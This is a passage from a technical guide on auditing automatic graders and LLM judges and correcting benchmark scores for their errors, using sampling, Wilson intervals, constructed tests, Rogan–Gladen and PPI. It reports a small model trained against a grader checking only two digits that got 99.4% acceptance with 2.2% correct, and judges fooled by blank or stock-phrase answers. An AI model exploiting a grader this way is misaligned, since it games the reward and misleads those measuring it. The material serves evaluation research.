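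Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not help identify them. Moya and colleagues show that any method using only the record will mislabel any given accepted response at least half the time in at least one of the situations that fit the record. They also prove that no training correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong acceptances without sacrificing correct responses.

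One experiment shows how many wrong answers a grader can accept. Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong earlier. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers also checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of test responses were correct. Checking all the accepted responses raised this only to 97.2%.

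The theorem assumes that the grader never rejects a correct response, although Moya and colleagues point out that dropping this assumption would not make the record sufficient. More importantly, the theorem applies only to people who know nothing else about the task. Someone who also knows that a problem has just one answer can tell that a grader which accepts both 10,000 and 10,001 has accepted at least one wrong answer. Searching for contradictions like this takes little effort, but it misses every mistake that the model makes consistently.

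### The audit, step by step

1. Write down the standard of correctness, with examples of borderline cases.
2. Sort the accepted responses into groups by model, topic and type of answer, and draw a random sample from each group.
3. Add a random sample of rejected responses and shuffle the two together.
4. Have two people mark every sampled response separately, without seeing the grader's verdict or the name of the model.
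5. Have them settle their disagreements, but keep a record of the original marks.
6. Weight each group by its share of all the responses when calculating the error rates.

The sample should include rejected responses as well as accepted ones. If it contains only accepted responses, the markers know the grader's verdict on every one, even if nobody shows it to them. The rejected responses are also needed to estimate the grader's recall.

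Writing the standard usually takes more than one attempt. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues finalized their guidelines on which omissions and how many mistakes a correct proof could contain only after four judges had graded about 300 proofs in a trial, around 35% of them twice. When MathArena graded olympiad proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues found that small phrasing problems in the rubrics often misled the judge models and caused much of their disagreement with human markers. An auditor who finds many false positives should therefore check whether the grader and the human markers were applying the same standard.

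A marker may recognise a model by its style even when the model's name is hidden. MathArena had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite every proof in a standard format, which makes recognition harder. But a rewriting model might silently repair a mistake, as the translator in *LeanSide* did, so the MathArena team checked by hand that Gemini followed its instructions to preserve the mathematics.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) shows one way to settle disagreements. Two experts separately graded 48 solutions from 0 to 7 and wrote a reason for every grade, then went through their disagreements together and agreed on one grade for each solution. Markers also need an option for when they cannot decide. The judges for the Open Proof Corpus could abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain, and they left fewer than 3% of its proofs marked as uncertain. An auditor can calculate the error rate twice,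 counting uncertain responses first as correct and then as incorrect.

### Dividing the sample between groups

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026) tested how to divide a fixed number of labels between groups. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, by the model's reported confidence. Because they had the full answer key, they could simulate an audit thousands of times and compare each estimate with the model's true accuracy of 80.54%.

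With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.46 points when each group got labels in proportion to its size. The best possible division reached 2.41 points, but it requires knowing in advance how much correctness varies within each group. A plain random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points. Equal division did worse than that because it put many of the labels in very small groups.

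The model's confidence was often badly wrong, but this did not bias the estimates, because Choi and colleagues used it only to form the groups and then sampled randomly within each one. Grouping by topic or answer type would not bias the estimates either. With a rule-based grader, answers can usefully be grouped by the stage at which they matched. Those that matched the key character for character are probably less likely to be false positives than those that passed only because of a numerical tolerance.

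Dividing the sample equally among groups makes sense if the aim is to compare them, for example to see whether a grader is more lenient with one model than another. A proportional sample might contain only a few responses from the smallest group.

A grader that mishandles one attempt at a problem will often mishandle other attempts at it, so an auditor should spread the sample over as many problems as possible. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based grader's failures on eight attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. By the formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to 2.18 votes, eight such attempts give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

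### A worked example

Suppose an auditor randomly draws 300 of the 3,000 accepted responses in the example above, and the markers find that 12 are wrong. The estimated accepted-error share is 12/300, or 4%, which corresponds to 120 wrong acceptances among the 3,000.

Another sample of 300 would probably contain a slightly different number of errors. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, runs between the two values of:

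(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found in the sample, n is the number of checks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.04 and n = 300, the interval is 2.3% to 6.9%, or about 69 to 206 wrong acceptances. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.8% to 6.2%. It works poorly for rare errors, and if the sample contains no errors, it gives an interval of zero width.

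The interval is valid only because the auditor chose the 300 at random. Without random selection, the labels would show only that at least 12 of the 3,000 accepted responses are wrong and at least 288 are right, so the share of errors could be anything from 0.4% to 90.4%. Choi and colleagues call such limits identification bounds. If the auditor had picked responses that looked suspicious, or the first 300 in the file, the auditor could not justify a narrower range.

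To get the false-positive rate, the auditor also needs to know how many wrong responses there were altogether. If all 2,000 rejections are right, there were 2,120 wrong responses and the grader accepted 120 of them, or 5.7%. If some of the rejected responses were in fact correct, there were fewer wrong responses in total, and the false-positive rate is higher:

| Rejected responses that were correct | Wrong responses in total | False-positive rate | Recall |
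|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,120 | 5.7% | 100% |
| 5% | 2,020 | 5.9% | 96.6% |
| 38.5% | 1,350 | 8.9% | 78.9% |

The figure in the last row comes from the audit of 226,000 rejected responses, which Gupta and Joshi cite. Assuming that every rejection is correct could therefore make a strict rule-based grader's false-positive rate look much too low.

### How many checks are enough

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many checks. In the example, estimating the share of accepted responses that are wrong to within one percentage point would require checking roughly 1,000 of the 3,000 accepted responses. Breaking the results down by model also requires more checks. If the 300 checks are split equally among five models, each model gets 60, and two errors in 60 give an interval of 0.9% to 11.4%.

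If an audit of n randomly chosen accepted answers finds no errors, the true share of errors is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true share is e, the chance that all n checks are clean is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean checks, the error share could still be as high as about 1%, or 30 wrong acceptances among 3,000.

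Audits that report no false positives are often too small to show much. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026) describes a check of 60 verdicts by a judge model on questions outside mathematics. Human markers found no false positives, but the judge had accepted only 16 of the 60 responses. Even if those 16 had been a simple random sample of its acceptances, up to about 17% of the acceptances could still have been wrong. (The 3/n rule gives 19%, because it is slightly too cautious for such small samples.)

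### Looking harder where graders disagree

When errors are rare, markers spend most of their time checking responses that the grader accepted correctly. A second grader can flag the doubtful cases. Suppose it accepts 2,850 of the 3,000 responses that the first grader accepted and rejects 150. The auditor then checks 100 of the 150 rejected responses, but only 200 of the 2,850 that both graders accepted.

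| Second grader | Accepted by the first grader | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 2,850 | 200 | 2 | 28.5 |
| Rejects | 150 | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 3,000 | 300 | 62 | 118.5 |

The raw share, 62 out of 300, is 20.7%, which is far too high because the auditor deliberately looked where errors were likely. The correct estimate counts each error as 1 divided by the chance that its response was sampled. An error among the disagreements counts as 150/100, or 1.5 errors, and one among the agreements counts as 2,850/200, or 14.25. The total is 118.5 errors, so the accepted-error share is 4.0%, about the same as before. But the standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, falls from about 1.1 percentage points to 0.7 with the same number of checks.

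Moya and colleagues use the same weights when they correct training with random audits. They warn that a very small chance of selection produces a large weight and a noisy estimate. The estimate excludes responses that have no chance of selection.

An auditor who checks only the disagreements would estimate 90 wrong acceptances, or 3%, with no allowance for errors that both graders make. Medical researchers call this shortcut discrepancy analysis. They retest only the patients on whom a new test and an imperfect older one disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of such methods, says that discrepancy analysis is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates.

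A sample of disagreements can show which of two graders is better, as in the audit of Omni-MATH-2 by Ballon and colleagues, but it can't give an overall error rate. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of systems that match patients to clinical trials, audited equal numbers of cases from four groups, although one group, in which both systems agreed with the reference, made up 82.1% of the total. The paper explains that the sample was meant to examine the doubtful cases and does not estimate how often clinicians would agree overall.

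An audit also needs a reasonable sample of the cases on which graders agree, because graders often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel did. In the example, two errors in 200 checks could mean about 8 to 102 shared errors among the 2,850. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a person review the cases that at least one of two judges seemed to get wrong, and a control sample that both seemed to get right. The reviewer did not see the benchmark's labels and could also answer "both", "neither" or "cannot determine". On one benchmark, the reviewer sided with neither judge in 11 of 69 disagreements. A form with only two options would have hidden this.

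### Tests with known answers

Some checks need no human markers because the auditor constructs the response and knows the right verdict in advance.

| Test | Key | Constructed answer | Right verdict | Likely fault if the grader gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent rewrite | 1/2 | 1/2 with a full stop after it | Accept | Punctuation upsets the comparison |
| Changed sign | x − 3 | x + 3 | Reject | The cleaning step loses signs |
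| Off by one | 10,000 | 10,001 | Reject | The tolerance is too loose |
| Dropped solution | −√2 and √2 | √2 | Reject | Nothing checks for completeness |
| Wrong endpoint | [0, 1) | [0, 1] | Reject | The grader ignores brackets |
| Blank response | 12 | Nothing | Reject | The grader accepts by default |
| Another problem's answer | 12 | 85 | Reject | A judge is ignoring the key |

Xin generated tests like these automatically, using 43 kinds of edit. When an edit preserves the meaning of a reference answer by construction, the edited answer is certain to be right, so a grader that rejects it has made an error and nobody has to review the case. A program can apply each edit to thousands of reference answers.

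Answers constructed to be wrong can turn out to be correct. Changing the sign of 0 has no effect, and adding 1 to an antiderivative that ends in "+ C" gives another correct antiderivative. An answer taken from another problem may also be right, especially if the only choices are "converges" and "diverges". Whether some edited answers are wrong depends on what the grader is supposed to handle. Xin put boxes, units and surrounding text in a separate category and did not count failures on them as errors. Xin also published the list of what each grader was expected to handle, so that others could dispute it.

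Blank and meaningless responses are especially useful for testing judge models. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3-70B marked responses containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase as correct 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. A grader that passes a fixed list of such tests may still be fooled by other strings. Another study trained judges to reject the strings that had fooled them, but a new search found others that the judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

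These tests reveal how a grader fails, but they don't measure how often it fails on real responses. Its false-positive rate depends on which mistakes the model makes:

false-positive rate = the sum, over all kinds of mistake, of (share of wrong answers with that mistake × share of those that the grader accepts)

Constructed tests measure only the second factor. Suppose a grader accepts every interval with a wrong bracket and rejects all other wrong answers. Its false-positive rate is 1% if wrong brackets make up 1% of a model's wrong answers, and 10% if they make up 10%. The auditor chose how many wrong brackets to put in the test, so the overall pass rate depends on that choice, just as Xin's off-by-one figure depended on the number of large keys.

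Random samples can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one accepted response in 1,000, a random sample of 300 accepted responses will miss it 74% of the time, but a test built to trigger that fault will find it at once. The auditor can then search the full record for real cases, such as every accepted answer that differs from its key only in a bracket, and count exactly how many false positives the fault caused.

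### How far to trust the markers

Short mathematical answers are easy to mark consistently. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people separately compared 400 short answers with their keys without seeing the grader's verdicts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was at least 0.95 on the mathematical questions but only 0.85 on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Two people can still agree on a wrong verdict if the key is wrong.

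Proofs are harder to audit because the marker's own errors can distort the result. Suppose 4% of the proofs a grader accepts are wrong, and a single marker randomly mislabels 5% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. That is about the estimated error rate of the judges for the Open Proof Corpus. The marker will correctly fail 3.8% of the accepted proofs and wrongly fail another 4.8%, so the audit will report that 8.6% are wrong, more than twice the true share.

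In practice the bias may go the other way, because human markers tend to overlook mistakes. A marker who misses one flawed proof in five would report 3.2% instead of 4%. If two markers miss mistakes independently at this rate and settle their disagreements correctly, together they would miss only one flawed proof in 25.

Final labels can hide how much the human markers disagreed. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree, comparing judge models with the pooled human labels often makes the models appear to match or surpass humans. An audit should therefore publish how much the markers originally agreed, alongside the final labels.

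Markers may also secretly ask an AI model for the answer. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had been fired for doing this. They reviewed ChatGPT's responses and did not mark mathematics, but any repetitive marking job carries the same temptation. One contractor said that, in a group of thousands, "tons" of people had been caught. Another, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst.

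For an audit, this kind of cheating is worse than ordinary carelessness. If the grader is a judge model and a marker asks the same model for help, the marker is likely to repeat its mistakes, and the audit will find few false positives. *JEV-as-a-Judge* makes a similar point about openly using a language model as a second rater. The model's agreement with a person doesn't show that it is independent of the judges under study, because it may fail in the same ways they do.

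Such markers are hard to catch. According to an internal document that Cox quotes, the people who review the contractors' work are not allowed to use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable. Contractors told Cox that reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. An auditor of mathematical answers can also slip constructed answers into the pile. This will expose markers who choose at random, but a marker who consults a good model will probably pass.

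AI help can be acceptable if the auditors know about it and test its effect. Partway through grading for the Open Proof Corpus, the judges began to receive summaries from o4-mini that pointed out possible gaps in each proof but gave no verdict. The judges said the summaries made them faster and more accurate. To check for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often the human judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. They left the summaries out of experiments in which o4-mini chose between proofs. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* had one of its 60 cases flagged for outside AI help, so it reported the agreement between the judge and the human labels both with that case (50 of 60) and without it (49 of 59).

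### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that train models with automatic graders, and most of it applies to benchmarks too. Together with Xin's recommendations and the needs of an audit, it suggests that a published score should come with:

- the grader's name and version, and whether the model trained against the same grader
- its settings, including the extraction rule, tolerance and time limit, or the full prompt and output limit for a judge model
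- the versions of the software it depends on, since Xin found that results can change with the version of a parsing library
- its coverage, and how the score counts responses that got no verdict
- the standard of correctness, how the auditor chose the sample, who marked it, and how often the markers agreed before settling their differences
- the false-positive rate and the rate of wrong rejections for each model, with intervals and the counts behind them
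- the results of constructed tests, listed by type of edit and kept separate from the error rates on real responses
- the verdicts and human labels themselves, if the problems are public

An audit should measure the grader's error rates on responses from the models being scored. For a model in training, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring these rates at the start and end of training.

Reporting each model separately matters because a grader can be lenient with one model and strict with another. *MathNet* (2026) compared four judge models with human experts on 35 olympiad-level problems. These are the scores they gave two of the models when the models had no extra material to help them:

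| Grader | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 46.8% | 84.8% | 38.0 |
| Llama 4 | 72.2% | 96.2% | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.6% | 74.3% | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o | 38.7% | 73.0% | 34.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 85.5% | 54.1 |

With only 35 problems, each score has a standard error of 3 to 8 points. Still, GPT-4.1's score for the DeepSeek model almost matched the experts' score, while its score for Claude was about 15 points too low. The four judges' average score for Claude was 46.0%, within a point of the experts' score, even though each judge was off by at least five points.

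## Correcting a reported score for grader errors

An audit measures a grader's recall and false-positive rate, which a researcher can use to estimate the score a perfect grader would have given. The estimate depends heavily on these rates, so if they are wrong, the corrected score can be less accurate than the reported one.

### Solving for the true accuracy

The formula comes from solving the score identity for the true accuracy:

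true accuracy = (observed score − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a model scores 60% under a grader with a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 10%. A model that got everything wrong would score 10%, and one that got everything right would score 97%, so the full range of true accuracy corresponds to an 87-point range of scores. A score of 60% is 50 points into that range, so the estimated true accuracy is 50/87, or 57.5%.

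### Building an interval

The calculation uses three measured numbers, each with its own sampling error. The observed score comes from the test set, which only the grader has marked. The recall and false-positive rate come from a calibration set, a smaller set of responses with both a grader's verdict and a human label. Lee and colleagues combine the three errors in one formula:

variance = [s(1 − s)/n + (1 − a)² × f(1 − f)/w + a² × r(1 − r)/c] / (r − f)²

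Here s is the observed score, n is the number of test responses, a is the corrected accuracy, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. The calibration set contains c correct and w wrong responses. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

With 1,000 test responses and 100 labelled responses of each kind, the example has a standard error of 2.6 points. About half of the variance comes from the test set, a third from the false-positive rate and a fifth from recall. Lee and colleagues also adjust the formula for small samples and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%, which gives an interval of 52.2% to 62.8%. With these 200 labels, even an unlimited test set would leave a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

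### Dividing the labels between right and wrong responses

The formula also shows where extra labels are most useful. If a model gets most problems wrong, its score depends mainly on the false-positive rate, which only wrong responses can reveal. For a good grader, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when:

w / c ≈ ((1 − s) / s) × √(f / (1 − r))

They start with a small pilot, for example ten correct and ten wrong responses, to get rough values of f and r. These are the best divisions of 200 labels for the grader in the example:

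| Observed score | Corrected score | Correct responses to label | Wrong responses to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.5% | 24 | 176 |
| 60% | 57.5% | 90 | 110 |
| 90% | 92.0% | 166 | 34 |

This is hardly better than an equal split at an observed score of 60%, but at 20% it cuts the margin of error from 6.6 to 5.4 points, again with 1,000 test responses.

Filling a quota of wrong responses is difficult because nobody knows which responses are wrong before labelling them. If they all came from responses the grader had rejected, the measured false-positive rate would be zero, whatever the true rate. Oversampling rejected responses requires the same weighting as in an audit.

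### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from the human labels and uses the automatic verdicts to make them more precise. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen responses, separate from the 1,000 in the test set, and get these results:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 112 | 3 | 115 |
| Wrong | 9 | 76 | 85 |
| Total | 121 | 79 | 200 |

Based on the human labels alone, the model's estimated accuracy is 57.5%. The grader accepted 60.5% of the answers in this sample and 60% of those in the test set, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than average. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts this 0.5-point difference from the human estimate, giving 57.0%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate from the same table is 56.9%.

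A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

estimate = human score + weight × (grader's score on the test set − grader's score on the labelled sample)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The best weight depends on how informative the verdicts are. In the table, 92.6% of accepted responses are correct, compared with only 3.8% of rejected ones, a difference of 0.888. Multiplying this difference by the test set's share of all responses, 1,000/1,200, gives a weight of 0.74 and an estimate of 57.1%.

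Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the grader is perfect. PPI++ with the best weight does at least as well as PPI. With a good grader the differences are modest. For the 97% and 10% grader, 200 random labels and 1,000 test responses, their formulas give these margins of error:

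| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.1 points |
| PPI | 4.5 points |
| PPI++ | 4.1 points |

With weak graders, the methods give intervals of very different widths. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time on both correct and wrong responses, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on real votes about which of two chatbots had answered better, with human labels for a random tenth of the votes (fewer than 50 per comparison). The average 90% interval was 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

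The Rogan–Gladen correction can even do worse than ignoring the grader and using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally good at recognising right and wrong responses must classify more than about 85% of each correctly before the correction can beat the human labels, even with unlimited automatic verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot votes met the condition for doing so. Graders with an answer key are often much more accurate on mathematics.

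An important advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the model's accuracy can differ between the calibration set and the test set. Suppose the labels in the example came from an easier benchmark, where the model's true accuracy was 90%. The grader would give it 88.3%, which is 1.7 points too low. PPI would apply the same 1.7-point correction to the harder benchmark, raising the observed 60% to 61.7%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 57.5%, provided the grader's two error rates were the same on both benchmarks. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

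PPI, in contrast, does not need constant error rates, but its labelled responses must be a random sample of those it scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* takes a third approach.

 This 2026 paper builds the grader's error rates into the estimate itself, and has a version that lets them vary between groups of responses.

### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by recall minus the false-positive rate, a quantity known as Youden's J. In the example, J is 0.87, so a one-point error in the observed score becomes a 1.15-point error in the corrected score. If recall is 55% and the false-positive rate is 45%, J is 0.10 and the same error becomes ten points. If the two rates are equal, J is zero and the correction is undefined.

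*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example. Judges read two small models' working on MMLU-Pro questions, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. On biology questions answered by Gemma 3 12B, one judge had a J of 0.09. The Rogan–Gladen interval for the model's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. With the same labels, PPI++ gave an interval of 75.5% to 85.5%, and the true value was 76.6%. PPI++ gives a narrower interval here because it reduces the weight on the grader's verdicts towards zero as the grader gets worse, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

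A second danger is having too few labelled errors. Suppose a calibration set from a strong model contains only ten wrong responses, and the grader accepted one of them. The measured false-positive rate is 10%, but its 95% Wilson interval runs from 1.8% to 40.4%. With recall fixed at 97%, this uncertainty matters little for the strong model. If it scored 92.7%, its corrected accuracy would be between 92% and 96% across the whole interval. For a weaker model that scored 60%, the corrected accuracy could be anywhere from 35% to 61%.

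Noise from small calibration sets can also scramble a ranking that was nearly right. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often people preferred their answers. They repeated the exercise with 100 random splits of the data and counted how often each method recovered the full human ranking:

| Judge | Share of data used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
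| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, correction did harm until the calibration set was four times as large.

The formula sometimes gives an impossible score. With the grader in the example, an observed score of 8% becomes −2.3%, and one of 98% becomes 101.1%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used Rogan–Gladen to estimate how often two reviews made similar points, and set negative estimates to zero. This is reasonable when the result is only slightly out of range, because chance can explain it. But if a model scores 5% on 10,000 responses, a false-positive rate of 10% is almost certainly wrong for that model, and reporting the corrected score as 0% would hide the error.

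### How a lenient grader can reverse a ranking

A grader can put the wrong model first if its error rate differs between models. For example, it might recognise every correct answer but accept 2% of model A's wrong answers and 10% of model B's, perhaps because B's mistakes tend to fall within the grader's tolerance.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 48% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 10% |
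| Points gained from wrong answers | 50% × 2% = 1.0 | 52% × 10% = 5.2 |
| Observed score | 51.0% | 53.2% |

Model A is truly two points better than model B, but B's reported score is 2.2 points higher. Testing on more problems would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

Correcting each score with that model's own rates restores the true values: (51 − 2)/98 gives 50% for A, and (53.2 − 10)/90 gives 48% for B. Correcting both with the average false-positive rate of 6% instead gives 47.9% for A and 50.2% for B, so B's lead grows slightly to 2.3 points. A shared correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same J, so it can widen the gap but never reverse it, as long as recall exceeds the false-positive rate.

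*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) measured this kind of distortion between prompts instead of between models. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer checked their answers for unsupported claims. The scorer's overall F1 score was 91.6%, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 responses per prompt, chance could explain much of that range.

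In a larger check on 300 matched cases, the scorer flagged 9.3 points more unsupported claims under one prompt than another, while a separate language model, used as the reference, found a difference of only 2.3 points. For a different pair of prompts, Crayton tried a Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates for each prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, but the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7, which is too wide to be useful.

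### Error rates borrowed from another model

Labelling is expensive, so it is tempting to measure a grader's error rates on one model and reuse them for the next. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives the error this causes in the new model's corrected score:

error = (a × change in recall + (1 − a) × change in false-positive rate) / J

Here a is the new model's true accuracy, the changes are measured from the old model to the new one, and J comes from the old model. In the example above, correcting B's score with A's rates gives an error of 52% × 8 points / 0.98, or 4.2 points, which is why B's corrected score would be 52.2% instead of 48%.

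Li tested this on AI systems that fix software bugs, using the results of running the code as the reference. Three judges saw only the bug report and the proposed fix. On the same bugs, they accepted failed fixes from stronger systems more often than from weaker ones, so correcting a stronger new version's score with the old version's rates would tend to make it too high. Over 20 pairs of versions, the raw scores misstated the gap between versions by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's rates raised that error to 19.5 points. The judges typically accepted 40% to 66% of failed fixes, so J was low, which magnified every mismatch in the rates.

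Fiedler's study included mathematics. The table shows estimates of Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points. The shared correction used error rates measured on Qwen alone.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw scores | Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | PPI++, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
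| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.3 |

In all four rows, the shared correction increased the error, and its 95% interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Using separate Rogan–Gladen rates avoided that false confidence, but the intervals for biology were more than 90 points wide. PPI++ performed best on mathematics. On biology, it got the direction of the lead right but greatly overstated its size.

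PPI++ does not make it safe to reuse one model's labels for another. Fiedler proves that with reused labels, the only weight that keeps PPI++ unbiased is 1/J, which turns the formula into Rogan–Gladen.

### One calibration set or several

One calibration set can serve several models if the grader's recall and false-positive rate are nearly the same for all of them. Using the same grader, prompt and problems does not guarantee this, because models make different mistakes. Checking it requires first labeling a sample from each model and comparing the rates. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, with intervals. A clear difference rules out sharing, but sharing can also fail without one, as it did in the mathematics results above, where the intervals for the difference included zero.

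The smaller the lead between two models, the more closely the grader's false-positive rates on them must match. Suppose both models are near 50% accuracy and the grader with a J of 0.87 has the same recall on each. By Li's formula, the false-positive rates would have to differ by about 17 points to create a ten-point corrected lead between equally accurate models. Modest samples from each model can rule that out. A difference of 3.5 points is enough to create a two-point lead, and ruling that out would take roughly 560 labelled wrong responses from each model.

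Each model therefore needs its own calibration set when the scores are close, J is low, the models differ greatly in ability or style, or one model was trained against the grader. The four judges in the MathNet comparison had very different biases towards Claude and the DeepSeek model, so shared rates would have been a poor choice there.

When two models' scores are close, it is often better to label both models' responses to the same problems and estimate the gap directly. PPI++ can then use the automatic verdicts to narrow the interval, but the improvement may be small if the judge is weak. In Li's study, with 80 labelled tasks, the judges' verdicts made the interval only 5% narrower.

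### Verdicts that change from run to run

A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same response. Developers usually try to prevent this by fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each under these conditions. On Arena-Hard, a set of general chatbot prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%.

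Much of this variation averages out. If a judge's verdict is effectively a coin toss on 100 of 1,000 responses, its total will typically vary by about five responses between runs, or half a percentage point. The choice of problems causes a larger standard error, about 1.5 points for a score near 60%. In Ayyagari's main test, the leading models were the same in all ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but about half of the neighbouring positions in the ranking were too close to separate. This was mainly because there were too few prompts, so running the judge again would not settle them.

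Individual verdicts benefit more from repetition. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models choose between pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each, at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the judge's own majority choice. Matching the 50-run majority 95% of the time took a vote of 11 runs on average. Mathematical grading with an answer key should usually be more stable, since the judge rarely has to choose between two good answers.

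Running a judge several times on the same answer only shows which verdict it usually gives, and that verdict may be wrong. If the judge usually accepts a wrong answer, taking a majority vote makes acceptance more likely, as it does with a panel of judges. Suppose a judge has a 30% chance of accepting each of half of a model's wrong answers, and a 70% chance of accepting each of the rest. Its false-positive rate stays at 50% however many runs are included in the vote.

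Repeated voting can also change a grader's error rates. If a published score uses the majority of 11 verdicts, the error rates used to correct it should be measured by grading the calibration set the same way, not with single verdicts.
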